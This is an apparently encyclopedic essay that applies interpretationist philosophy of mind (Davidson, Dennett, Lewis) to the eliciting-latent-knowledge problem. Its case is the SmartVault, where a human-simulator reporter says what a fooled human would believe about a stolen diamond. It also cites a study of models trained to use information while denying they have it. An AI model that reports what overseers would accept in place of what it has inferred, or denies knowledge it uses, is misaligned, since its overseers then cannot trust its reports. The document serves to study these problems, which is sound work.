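# Interpretationism and whether behaviorally identical AI reporters differ in content

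## Two reporters and the question of what their answers mean

Interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind and language, holds that a system has whatever beliefs, desires and meanings the best interpretation assigns to it, and has them because that interpretation assigns them. Philosophers developed the view with human speakers in mind. AI safety research describes a stranger case, in which two question-answering systems give the same answer to every training question, but one reports what an AI model has inferred about the world and the other predicts what a human would say. This raises the question of whether their answers mean the same thing.

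Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described the two systems in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that looks for ways to keep powerful AI systems doing what people want. By latent knowledge they meant information that a trained model relies on but that its ordinary outputs do not reveal, and they wanted a training method that would get a model to report it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which proposes a way to prepare language models for stricter oversight than they face in training, still contrasts the two systems under the same names.

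### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is an imaginary building that guards a diamond. It has a camera and many actuators, which an AI system operates because no person could operate them well. The system's core is a predictor, a trained model that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. Humans judge some of the forecast videos, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and the system then searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast video would win approval.

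The search optimizes the video. A plan that stops the thief does well, but so does one that leaves a convincing fake on the pedestal or makes the camera go on showing a diamond after the thief has taken it. The human judges cannot tell these plans apart by reading them, because many plans are too complicated for them to follow. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them because a capable enough planner might defeat those too.

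Yet to predict correctly that the camera will show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must have computed somewhere that something would interfere with the camera. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second output that shares the part of the predictor's computation that infers what is happening, and that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. The obvious way to train it is on questions whose answers humans already know with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, tampering so clumsily that anyone can see it, and people label the results. The hope is that a reporter that answers all these easy questions correctly will also answer correctly off distribution, on kinds of inputs absent from training. Here those inputs are the cases in which the video would fool a human.

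### How the two reporters work

To show how this hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor makes its predictions with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a rule for the probability of each variable's values given the values of the variables pointing to it. The predictor fills in the variables for the first part of the video and for the action sequence, computes a joint probability distribution over all the others, and reads off the second part of the video. If it predicts that the video will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with the camera, that joint distribution has to include the tampering.

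The human also has a Bayes net, but with different variables. A human labeler sees the first part of the video, the actions and the second part, infers how probable different states of affairs are, and answers using the variables relevant to the question. Nobody supposes that real models or people are this simple. Christiano and colleagues defend the simplification because a training method meant to work however the predictor thinks should also work when it thinks in such a simple way.

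The direct translator computes a value for each variable in the human's net from everything the predictor has inferred. Suppose the human has one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack", while the predictor has a variable for every point in space recording what is there. The translator finds the diamond among these points and sets the human's variable to match. It then answers as the human would from those values.

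The human simulator carries over only the first part of the video, the actions and the predicted second part. It then runs the human's inference on them to get its answer. This answer is what the human would believe after watching the video, whereas the translator's answer is what the human ought to believe.

An appendix to the 2021 report makes the contrast exact in a toy universe, the Game of Life, where cells on a grid switch on and off by fixed rules. The predictor tracks individual cells. Humans see only how many cells are live in each large block of the grid, and they think in terms of objects, such as a small thing that drifts diagonally. Write p(w) for the probability that the predictor gives to a complete cell history w, obs(w) for the counts a human would see in that history, and q(h | obs(w)) for the probability that a human who saw those counts would give to a history h described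 in terms of objects. Asked how probable it is that an object of some type is at a given place and time, the two reporters compute:

- direct translator: the sum of p(w) over every w that has the object's cell pattern at that place and time;
- human simulator: the sum, over every w, of p(w) times the total q(h | obs(w)) of the histories h that have the object there.

In the simulator's formula, p(w) is only a weight, and the total it multiplies depends on the cell history only through obs(w). Two histories that look the same to a human therefore give the same total, even if the cells did different things. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a later review of proposed solutions, includes such a pair for the vault. The diamond is safe in one world, and in the other someone has hacked the camera and taken it, but the video is identical. When asked whether the diamond is still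 on the pedestal, the simulator answers "yes" in both worlds, while the translator answers "yes" in the first and "no" in the second.

It is an open question how the translator's functions should work in general. The Alignment Research Center's announcement, *ARC's first technical report*, calls the mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's the core difficulty. Christiano and colleagues admit in a footnote that they cannot say precisely what the functions should do, or even why anyone should expect them to exist. Their intuition is that both nets predict well because each corresponds to reality, so translation can go from the predictor's net to reality and then to the human's net. This assumes that the parts of each net stand for things in the world, which is what a theory of content has to explain.

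### Why training does not separate them

Training adjusts a reporter to lower its loss, which measures how far its answers are from the labels. On the easy cases the human's beliefs are correct, so what the human would believe is also what the human should believe. The two reporters therefore give the same answers and have the same loss, so the data don't favor either one. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce.

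Human mistakes make the problem worse. Suppose that each answer that disagrees with its label adds one point of loss, and that the labelers misjudge the video on k of N questions. The simulator reproduces their mistakes and has an average loss of zero. The translator gives the true answer in those k cases, so its average loss is k/N. Training that only minimizes loss will then favor the simulator, even if k is small. Christiano and colleagues put the tolerable error rate at well below one in 10,000 if the translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, and at about one in a billion if it takes a billion. They think such rates may be within reach. One remedy is to penalize a reporter only for answers that a human confidently judges worse than some alternative. They still spend most of their effort on the case of perfect data, because the two reporters have equal loss even then.

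Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a version of both points. They call an agent robustly capable if it acts optimally under every change in its environment, and an evaluation simulator if it says whatever its evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes mistakes with a learnable pattern during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator (random mistakes need not have this effect). If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided the method does not favor some robustly capable agents over others. The theorem therefore does not rule out methods that use more than the agent's answers and favor one kind of internal computation.

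Christiano and colleagues consider using better data to distinguish the two reporters. A trusted person would operate the vault, try to fool the other humans, and then label what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would make mistakes on this data. But a reporter that does the best possible inference in the human's net would usually spot the operator's trick, so its answers would again match the translator's. It would fail later, when the AI used some fact that the human's net lacks, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the camera's memory. Giving the humans AI assistants broadens what they understand, but the simulator then imitates that broader understanding. "Human simulator" therefore describes a family of reporters, one for each standard of human judgment that might supply the labels.

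### Three differences behind the word "honest"

Christiano and colleagues often call the translator the honest reporter. This label, though natural, conflates three differences, and separating them requires two terms from philosophy. The content of a state or an answer is what it represents as being the case, and so what would make it true. A propositional attitude is a mental state that takes a stance toward some content. Belief is the standard example, and Friedl and colleagues note that the most common philosophical account treats belief as a propositional attitude. A guard who believes that the diamond is on the pedestal and a thief who hopes that it is there have different attitudes with the same content.

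Now take the vault after an undetectable theft. The simulator answers "yes". What is wrong with that answer?

The answer "yes" may simply be false. On this description, both reporters are talking about the diamond, and "yes" means that the diamond is there when it is actually gone. Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if the value it reports is the actual value. This doesn't depend on what the speaker believes, so an innocent mistake counts as untruthful. Their example is a football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When the linesmen wrongly report an offside, the referee repeats the error, so his call is untruthful even though nobody would accuse him of lying.

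Or perhaps the answer is insincere, because the speaker believes one thing and says another. Friedl and colleagues reserve the word "honest" for answers that give the value most probable according to the agent's own model of the world. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained language models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. These models seem insincere because what they do with the information doesn't match what they say about it. The vault shows a similar mismatch, since the predictor uses the theft to forecast the video while the reporter says that all is well. But the human simulator never uses the predictor's variables for the diamond's position. This reporter alone may have no belief about the diamond to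 hide, so any lie would have to be attributed to the predictor and reporter together.

A third possibility is that the simulator's "yes" means something different from the translator's "yes". The world reading takes "yes" to mean that the diamond is there, and the answer reading takes it to mean that a human watching would say so. On the answer reading, the simulator's "yes" is true whether or not the diamond has been stolen, and it does not contradict the translator's "no". People sometimes talk this way. An anthropologist who can predict whom a village will call a witch may write "she is a witch" in her notes, meaning only that the village says so, and a reader who concluded that she believes in witches would have misread her. If the two reporters differ in this way, they would also have been giving the same answers with different contents during training.

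The formal definition of honesty shows that we must know what an answer means before we can judge whether it is true or sincere. Friedl and colleagues assume that every variable has a unique name in a language that the developers and the agent share, so that a question picks out one variable and an answer reports its value. Let Y be whether the diamond is present and H what a human would say about it. If the simulator's answers report Y, it is dishonest whenever the predictor has registered a theft that a human would miss. If its answers report H, and it simulates the human well, it meets the definition in every case. Friedl and colleagues do not claim this themselves, but it can be inferred from their definition. They list the shared language among their limiting assumptions, and say that problems of reference could make it hard even to define the task for an AI whose concepts differ greatly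 from ours.

### What the predictor "knows"

Christiano and colleagues are careful about saying that the predictor knows about the theft, although the phrase "latent knowledge" suggests that it does. They put "knows" in quotation marks when they first apply it to the predictor. Their formal goal is a model that never gives an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than another available answer, but they "don't pretend to have a formal definition" of "knows". Instead, they offer seven informal criteria that, if all are met, strongly suggest that a model knew better. None of the seven is meant to be necessary, and the final decision rests on human judgment.

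Some of the criteria concern the question. It must be unambiguously about something in the real world, the two candidate answers must be very different, and the thing in question must have observable effects that the human roughly understands. Another is that the AI must understand how the human uses the relevant words well enough to predict what the human would say about hypothetical cases. The remaining three concern the model's task and its inner workings. What the model should output must depend on the thing in question. Some feature of the model's computation must reliably track that thing and lower the model's loss by doing so. On the particular input at issue, that feature must give the model a lower loss than it would have had if its stated answer had been the better one.

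This list, which covers both behavior and internal mechanism, sets a demanding standard for evidence that the predictor carries information about the theft. It helps much less in determining what the reporter's answer means. The first criterion fixes what the human's question is about but assumes that the reporter's "yes" answers that question. The language criterion doesn't justify that assumption, because a good human simulator can predict what people say about diamonds in any situation, and the anthropologist could do the same for her village. A reporter that can predict how others use a word might use it as they do, or might use it to report on them.

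This hardly matters for Christiano and colleagues' purposes. They want a reporter that answers "no" when the diamond is gone, and a "yes" that is true on some unusual reading does not help protect the diamond. They list defining "honesty" among the problems they are not working on. But the issue does come up in their discussion of ontology mismatch, where an AI's concepts don't match ours. They write that as language models become harder to understand, it will become less clear whether the models use words to explain their own beliefs or only to predict what a human would say.

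That way of putting it supposes that there is a fact for us to be unclear about. An interpretationist has to ask where such a fact would come from. On that view, a single interpretation assigns the simulator's meanings and beliefs together, so nobody can first look up what the simulator means by "yes" and then check it against the simulator's beliefs. If content is whatever the best interpretation assigns, which of the reporters' differences in meaning, truth and sincerity remain?

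## Interpretationism in Davidson, Dennett and Lewis

The answer depends on what makes one interpretation better than another, and interpretationists disagree about that. But they agree that a guard believes the diamond is safe because the interpretation that best fits the facts about him includes that belief, and not the other way round. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* accordingly treats interpretationism as a metaphysical claim about what determines the contents of a subject's mental states.

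In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compares two views of whether a person has a certain belief. One treats it like the question of whether she has caught a virus, an internal matter of fact that observers can guess at. The other treats it like the question of whether she has style or talent, which people tend to answer by saying that it depends on what you're interested in. Dennett reluctantly calls the second view "interpretationism" and declines to choose between the two. He thinks belief is perfectly objective, but that an observer can discern it only by adopting a particular strategy for predicting behavior. Later writers count that combination as interpretationism too.

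### What the view claims

Interpretationism is a view about what makes it true that a person thinks something, though it is easily mistaken for advice on how to find out what people think. An interpretation, in the relevant sense, is an assignment of beliefs, desires and meanings to a system. It exists whether or not anyone has thought of it, as the product of two large numbers does before anyone multiplies them. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) explains that his question about what a man believes and means is "how do the facts determine these facts?", rather than how we could find them out. He uses an all-knowing interpreter only to dramatize that question.

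Content is therefore not limited to what human observers can detect. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* gives the example of bees, whose visual systems respond to ultraviolet light. We can't see that light with the naked eye, but this is no reason to deny that bees perceive ultraviolet colors. Similarly, if nobody could tell a direct translator from a human simulator, it would not follow that their answers mean the same.

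Behaviorism is the different view that behavior and dispositions to behave settle every fact about the mind. An interpretationist can accept or reject behaviorism, because it concerns only which facts an interpretation has to fit. In *Interpretivism*, Byrne borrows the philosopher Christopher Peacocke's example of a human body that has no brain and is controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast list of what a typical human would do in each situation, so the body behaves exactly as a human would. Peacocke thinks the body has no beliefs. Byrne finds this debatable, but points out that an interpretationist who agrees with Peacocke can take the relevant inner facts into account when interpreting the body.

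Functionalism is closer to interpretationism. It holds that a mental state is whatever state has a certain causal role. The belief that it is raining, for instance, might be the state that the sight of rain produces and that leads people to pick up umbrellas. David Lewis and Donald Davidson were both interpretationists, but *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* notes that only Lewis was a functionalist about beliefs and desires. In the usual form of functionalism, an inner state fills each role, but an interpretation can be the best one for a whole person even if no separate inner state corresponds to each belief in it.

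Any version of interpretationism must specify a base of non-mental facts that an interpretation has to fit, constraints that rank interpretations of the same base, and a rule for selecting a winner. If the constraints and the rule are the same for everyone, then two systems with exactly the same base have the same best interpretation, or the same tied interpretations. Lewis presupposes throughout his inquiry that two people who are physical duplicates, with the same history and surroundings, cannot differ in what they believe, desire or mean. The two reporters' answers can therefore differ in content only if something in the base differs between them.

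### Davidson: sentences held true

Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language and has to work out from scratch both what the speaker means and what the speaker believes. He called this radical interpretation. It descends from a thought experiment by his teacher W. V. O. Quine, whose translator had as evidence only the speaker's assent to or dissent from sentences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that Davidson also allowed his interpreter to know which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. A typical piece of evidence is that the speaker holds "Es regnet" true at a given time if and only if it is raining near her then.

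The interpreter uses this evidence to construct a theory of truth for the language, modeled on the theories that the logician Alfred Tarski devised for formal languages. The theory has a finite number of axioms. One might state that "Der Schnee" refers to snow, and another that all and only white things satisfy "ist weiss". Together they entail that "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. Because the axioms apply to words, and the same words recur in different sentences, a short list of axioms can give the truth conditions of infinitely many sentences. Davidson holds that someone who knows those conditions knows what the sentences mean.

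But the theory's results could all be true and still be useless. For example, "Der Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green, because snow is white and grass is green. Davidson therefore tests the theory as a whole. The word "Schnee" appears in many other sentences, which the speaker holds true around snow and not around grass, so a theory that connects the word with grass will give wrong results for some of them.

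The harder problem is that a speaker holds a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what she believes. An interpreter who knew either could infer the other, but the interpreter starts with neither. Davidson's solution is the principle of charity. If the speaker holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining around her, the interpreter assumes that she believes it is raining, and infers that this is what the sentence means. The interpreter then checks the guess against further occasions. The best interpretation is the one whose truth conditions, taken together, best fit the sentences the speaker holds true while making her intelligible. Philosophers formulate charity in rival ways, and the choice of formulation will matter a good deal to whether the reporters differ in content.

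Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation can pass this test. One theory might take "Rome" to refer to Rome and "is a city in Italy" to be true of cities in Italy. Another might take "Rome" to refer to an area 100 miles south of Rome, and the predicate to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Both theories make "Rome is a city in Italy" true, and every other sentence can be reinterpreted in the same way without changing whether it is true. Davidson compared the choice between the theories to the choice between Fahrenheit and centigrade. Either theory works if the interpreter uses it consistently, and the existence of two temperature scales does not show that temperature is unreal.

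In his other example, the choice of interpretation affects whether a sentence is true. A woman calls emeralds "blue". She may mean green and be right about emeralds, or mean blue and be wrong about them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson held that nothing in the world decides between these interpretations. Similarly, the human simulator's "yes" after a hidden theft is false on the world reading and true on the answer reading. Davidson did not draw this parallel, and the vault case may offer more evidence for choosing an interpretation than he allowed in the emerald case.

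A weakness of Davidson's version is that its starting evidence already includes mental facts, since holding a sentence true is an attitude toward it. Byrne asks why the interpreter may assume this attitude but not beliefs and meanings, when all three seem to be in "the same leaky boat". The assumption does little harm with a human speaker, because nobody doubts that she takes some sentences to be true, but making it about a reporter that has learned to output "yes" presupposes part of what is in dispute.

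It is also unclear whether Davidson was describing what makes claims about content true, since he asked what an interpreter could know. Byrne quotes a claim that connects the two questions: Davidson says that what a fully informed interpreter could know about a speaker's meaning "is all there is to learn". If so, her verdict matches the facts. But in a late reply to critics, Davidson denied ever arguing that every language is open to radical interpretation, which Byrne finds hard to reconcile with other things Davidson wrote.

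### Dennett: prediction and real patterns

Dennett describes three ways to predict what a thing will do. In the physical stance, the predictor uses the thing's physical makeup and the laws of physics. In the design stance, the predictor assumes that the thing works as its makers designed it to. Almost anyone can predict this way when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, the predictor treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to desire, and predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

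Dennett's predictor attributes the beliefs and desires that a system ought to have. The beliefs are all the truths that are relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will cite mostly true beliefs. For example, someone may believe a false rumor because he correctly believes that Jones told it to him and that Jones is clever. The desires are for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, and for whatever the system believes to be a means to these. The predictor starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lowers the estimate as needed.

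Dennett then makes what he calls the "perverse claim" that to be a believer is nothing more than to be a system whose behavior this strategy reliably predicts. To believe some particular thing is for that belief to appear in the most predictive interpretation. The base is therefore behavior in its circumstances, and the rule for selecting the best interpretation is predictive success.

One worry is that the strategy works on everything. A lectern, for example, behaves just like a rational agent that believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants to stay there. Dennett answers that this attribution adds no predictive power, because we already knew the lectern would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the opposite worry. Martians who could predict every human movement from the motions of particles would find us as simple as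 engineers find thermostats, so perhaps we are believers only to observers as limited as ourselves. Dennett replies that these Martians would miss a real regularity. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers and vocal cords, but they would not see that countless other motions would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

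In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern exists in data if some description of the data is more efficient than a bit-by-bit one, whether or not anyone can find that description. He illustrates this with six frames, each made of ten rows of ninety dots, in which noise obscures a pattern of black bars to varying degrees. Transmitting a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. For the cleanest frame, it is much shorter to say "ten black, ten white, and so on" and then list the few dots that don't fit. In the noisiest frame, listing the exceptions takes up all the bits that the description saved. Dennett made that frame with the same program as the others, but he denies that it still contains an indiscernible pattern of bars.

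He applies the test to minds using the Game of Life, the grid of cells that Christiano and colleagues also used for their toy predictor. In principle, one can build a computer inside the game from about ten trillion cells and have it play chess against itself. An observer could predict its future by applying the rule for single cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, or she could work out White's best move and predict that the computer will make it. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly or stray cells may wreck the machine, but it saves a huge amount of work. A Martian would save about as much by interpreting human beings.

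So Dennett's beliefs are real in roughly the way that centers of gravity are. Dennett contrasts this view with Jerry Fodor's, that a pattern of belief is real only if it matches a pattern of structures in the brain. Dennett thinks that many small causes can add up to an orderly pattern in behavior, without any orderly underlying process that the behavior noisily copies. His position was not always so clear. In *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, Fodor and Lepore quote his 1987 sketch of an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs or desires.

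Two patterns can also be real in the same data. In one of Dennett's examples, Jones bets on the next dot using a simple pattern and expects many errors, while Brown uses a more complicated pattern and expects few. If both get rich, there may be no grounds for saying that only one is right. Dennett likewise holds that when two interpretations of beliefs predict equally well, and better than any other, no further fact determines which is correct, though the tie itself is an objective fact. He thinks such ties are practically negligible for human beings.

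His reason is that a more complex system allows fewer interpretations. We might credit a thermostat with the belief that the room is too cold. But the same mechanism, connected differently, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its state concerns the temperature only because of what it is connected to. If the device also had an eye that could recognize shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the job of buying its own fuel, each addition would rule out other things its states could be about, until in practice only one interpretation was left. By this standard, a reporter that can output only "yes" or "no" seems more like the thermostat than like a person, at least when considered apart from the predictor. This is an inference from Dennett's example, but it suggests that ties he could dismiss for humans may be common among reporters.

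### Lewis: solving for Karl

Lewis starts from the largest base of facts. He imagines someone named Karl, and lets P stand for the whole truth about Karl as a physical system. P includes his movements, the light and sound that reach him, the charges of his particles and his entire physical history. It also includes how these facts depend on one another, and so what would have happened if things had gone differently. The task is to solve for three unknowns from P. Ao is Karl's beliefs and desires as we would put them in our language, Ak is the same attitudes as he would put them in his, and M is what his sentences mean, given mainly as the conditions under which they are true.

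The base thus includes, from the start, what goes on inside Karl's head. Lewis is stricter about the constraints, which have to come from what everybody already knows about how beliefs, desires, meanings and actions are normally related. That shared knowledge gives the words "belief" and "meaning" their sense, so a principle drawn from specialized science would be about something else. Lewis lists six constraints but allows that some may be redundant and others missing.

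Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis allows for error, where a cruder version would simply give Karl our beliefs. A single method of learning from experience should lead to roughly our beliefs given our evidence and roughly Karl's given his. If Karl's only evidence is a doctored video that would have fooled us too, we should interpret him as falsely believing that the diamond is on its pedestal. The interpretation should also give Karl basic values that we share, with some room for differences of upbringing, such as whether he has learned to like raw eel.

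The rationalization principle connects these attitudes to Karl's bodily movements. If his arm goes up, his beliefs and desires should make that a good thing for it to do, as they would if he believed that a taxi was approaching and wanted it to stop. Lewis states this in terms of decision theory: what Karl did should have had the highest expected utility, or tied for it, among everything he could have done at that moment. The expected utility of an act is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of how much Karl wants each outcome times how probable he thinks it is, given the act. Lewis means bare bodily movement here, so P includes the fact that Karl's fingers moved in a certain way but not that he signed a check, because this already says something about his intentions.

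Truthfulness connects Karl's language to his beliefs and desires. In Lewis's example, Karl's language looks like Pig Latin, and "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present. Karl should then want not to say it unless there is a lion, and should believe that there is one when he hears it. He should also believe that the people he talks to share this desire, respond in the same way, and expect the same of him. When a group of speakers has these attitudes, they have what Lewis calls a convention of truthfulness.

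Generativity requires that a finite set of rules, preferably simple and uniform, yield the assignment of meanings. The word "itewhay", for example, should contribute the same thing to a sentence about snow as to a sentence about milk. An interpretation that gave every sentence its own unrelated meaning would do badly by this standard, even if it matched everything Karl ever said.

Under the manifestation principle, if Karl is disposed to say a sentence such as "ownsnay isyay itewhay", he should normally believe what it expresses, unless he has some special reason for deception or secrecy. Finally, the triangle principle requires the three unknowns to be consistent. If this sentence is true exactly when snow is white, and Karl believes it to degree 0.9 in his own language, then he must also believe to degree 0.9 what we would express by "snow is white".

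An interpreter could apply the six principles in various orders. In Lewis's reconstruction of Davidson's order, the interpreter assigns Karl beliefs provisionally by charity, uses his speech to identify which sentences he accepts, and then adjusts beliefs and meanings together until they fit. The interpreter assigns desires last. Lewis objects that this method relies too much on language as a manifestation of belief and too little on everything else that people do. It doesn't use the principle of truthfulness, and it doesn't use Karl's actions to constrain his beliefs. He suspects that the middle step, taken by itself, is severely indeterminate.

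Lewis would start with all of Karl's behavior, treating speech as more movement to explain, and fill in beliefs and desires by charity and rationalization. He would then fix meanings using truthfulness and generativity. The triangle principle supplies the rest, and the manifestation principle should then be satisfied without further work. The emerald example shows why this order might help. Suppose that the woman who calls emeralds "blue" also silently sorts them with leaves rather than with the sky. Her sorting is evidence that she believes they are green, and it doesn't depend on what she means by "blue".

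If a system only answers questions, Lewis's first step has very little evidence to use, because the answers are the only behavior to rationalize. Lewis was not writing about such systems. He also did not insist on settling attitudes before meanings. If doing so turned out to lose something, he would be content to have the all-knowing interpreter try every complete solution at once.

The three versions compare as follows.

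| | Davidson | Dennett | Lewis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances | A system's behavior in its circumstances | All physical facts about Karl, including his history and what would have happened |
| Constraints | Charity; a finite theory of truth for the language | The beliefs and desires a rational system ought to have, given its place and purpose | Charity, rationalization, truthfulness, generativity, manifestation, triangle |
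| Rule of selection | Best overall fit with the sentences held true | Most predictive | Best conformity to all six principles |
| Order | Belief and meaning together | Belief and desire, with speech as one source of evidence | Belief and desire, then meaning |
| Indeterminacy accepted | What words refer to, and some trade-offs between false belief and unusual meaning | Ties between equally predictive interpretations, negligible for humans | Grammar and the meanings of parts of sentences, and compromises where no solution fits perfectly |

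The last row matters most for the reporters. Lewis refuses to accept two perfect solutions that differ in Karl's beliefs, his desires or the truth conditions of his sentences. If someone proved that his constraints allowed this, he would conclude that a constraint was missing. He does grant that different grammars may serve a language equally well, and that a person with confused desires, such as a compulsive thief, may fit several imperfect interpretations. If the world reading and the answer reading both fitted a reporter perfectly, Davidson and Dennett could say that there is no fact about which is right, while Lewis would look for a seventh constraint. He later added one, a preference for meanings that pick out natural properties.

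Lewis calls his refusal a credo and gives little argument for it beyond the lack of convincing counterexamples. It was reasonable to rely on this when the examples were human speakers, but it is weaker support for a verdict about hypothetical machines designed to be as hard to tell apart as possible.

### Does interpretation presuppose a mind?

Byrne gives the most explicit statement of a related view, which he calls interpretivism. A person believes that p if and only if an ideal Interpreter with suitable information would tend to credit them with that belief. Byrne holds that if this thesis is true, we could know it by reflection alone. He excludes the person's beliefs and desires from the Interpreter's information, because including them would make the thesis trivial. Dennett and Davidson conceive of the Interpreter differently. Dennett's is an ordinary person without ordinary failings,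 who has perfect concentration and, if necessary, hidden cameras. Davidson's is like an anthropologist in a completely unfamiliar land, working from sparse data about which sounds people make in which circumstances.

One objection to the formula is that it leaves the Interpreter's own beliefs unexplained. If x's beliefs consist in what the Interpreter would believe about x, then her beliefs need an account too. Bringing in a second Interpreter starts a regress, and making x her interpreter is circular. The philosopher Robert Williams, quoted in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, similarly objects to Dennett that if each person's beliefs depended on the perspective of someone else with attitudes of his own, the result would be "a morass of circularities".

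Byrne responds that interpretivism should give up claiming to say what facts about belief consist in, because a biconditional of this kind does not make either side more basic than the other. He adds that Lewis is not an interpretivist by this standard. This disagreement is about a label, but it shows how Lewis escapes the objection. Lewis does not need an Interpreter, because the best interpretation is the assignment that conforms best to the constraints, and it would be the best even if nobody were there to make it.

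Lewis's version still refers to our minds in one respect, because his principle of charity compares Karl's beliefs with ours. If Karl is one of us, the comparison requires only that some method lead from our evidence to our beliefs, which rules out very little. Lewis anticipates the complaint that charity relies on our opinion, and he asks whether we should rely on an opinion we don't hold. A better reply would be to state charity as a standard of good reasoning from evidence. We would use our own judgment to say what the standard is, but it would not be a fact about us.

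Those who want to keep the interpreter can follow Tadeusz Zawidzki, who defends Dennett. *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* reports his reply that interpreting others is itself behavior, with its own pattern, which further interpreters could discern in the same way. Nothing beyond patterns of behavior and dispositions is involved at any stage. This answers the charge that interpretationism adds minds to the world without accounting for them. But it doesn't explain content in content-free terms, since it still identifies the relevant patterns as the ones interpreters pick out. Lewis's reply is therefore more useful in the case of the reporters, where the dispute is over what gives an answer its content.

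Another of Byrne's objections concerns what the base must contain. You are walking alone in a forest and notice a rabbit in the grass. You think "a rabbit", give no outward sign of it, and have forgotten it by the end of the walk. You certainly had the belief, but an Interpreter who knew only your actual movements could not tell. The belief would have shown if you had met a hunter and told him where the rabbit was. So the Interpreter would have to know what you would have done, and real interpreters, such as neighbors or anthropologists, know far too little of this. Byrne concludes that interpretivism is false. The objection does not refute Lewis's version, because P already includes what would have happened in other circumstances. In the SmartVault, the two reporters' answers in training correspond to your movements on the walk, and what each would answer after an undetectable theft corresponds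 to your conversation with the hunter.

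## Which behavior counts, and of which system

Byrne's walker in the forest shows why an interpretationist might care about what a subject would have said. In the case of the two reporters, the interpretationist has to decide whether the base includes the answers they would give to questions nobody asks. She also has to decide which system's behavior she is interpreting, since each reporter is part of a larger machine.

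### Three grades of behavioral identity

Let an input x be a question together with the first part of a video and a plan of action. Write T(x) for the translator's answer to x and S(x) for the simulator's. "Behaviorally identical" can then mean any of the following, each stricter than the one before:

- identical in training: T(x) = S(x) for every input in the training set;
- identical in fact: T(x) = S(x) for every input that the reporters ever receive, in training or afterwards;
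- identical in principle: T(x) = S(x) for every possible input.

Christiano and colleagues claim only that the two reporters behave identically "on the training set". The reporters' behavior is not identical in principle, because they give different answers about an undetectable theft. A pair that gave the same answers on every input would be a different and harder case.

Whether the standard pair is identical in fact depends partly on luck. The two reporters can disagree even if nobody ever tampers with the camera. The SmartVault considers many plans before it carries one out, and the reporter lets humans ask about a plan's forecast outcome and reject the plan if they don't like the answer. If the search proposes a plan that would fool a human, and someone asks whether the diamond would still be on its pedestal, the two reporters give different answers. But if the owner sells the diamond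 and switches off the vault the day after training, the reporters are identical in fact for a reason unrelated to how either of them works.

Where the simulator and the translator disagree also depends on which human the simulator simulates. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. A trusted operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 90 and 17 and concludes that the camera is working. A simulator of this observer disagrees with the translator about the plan, but a simulator that checks all hundred vulnerabilities agrees with it. Labels from the operator can therefore change which simulator is identical to the translator in training without making any simulator identical to it in principle.

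### Answers to questions that nobody asks

If the base includes only actual answers, what a simulator meant during training may depend on what someone asks it later. For example, two vaults might contain exact copies of the same simulator. The owner of one switches it off after training. The other stays in service, and a year later someone asks it about a plan that would fool a human. Only this second simulator ever gives an answer that the translator would not have given. The two simulators may therefore have meant different things by "yes" during training, even though they were physically the same at the time.

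Most interpretationists avoid this result by including dispositions, or what a system would do in circumstances that may never arise. Lewis's manifestation principle already concerns the sentences that Karl "could be made to utter", not only those he utters. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, spell out when beliefs, desires and intentions explain a system's behavior well enough for an interpretationist to attribute them. Roughly, the explanation has to be sufficiently simpler than its rivals, and accurate enough across a wide enough range of counterfactual circumstances. Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is about as simple as explaining the fall by gravity, but it leads to worse predictions about what apples do in other situations. A desire for coffee explains a purchase far more simply than cell biology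 does, and any accuracy gained by using biology is too small to justify the added complexity. *AI Wellbeing* (2025), a paper on whether AI systems can have lives that go well or badly, also treats interpretationism as a view about how an agent is disposed to act.

If the base includes dispositions, an interpretationist can distinguish the two reporters in the standard pair without looking at how either one computes its answers. Throughout training, the reporters were disposed to answer differently about an undetectable theft.

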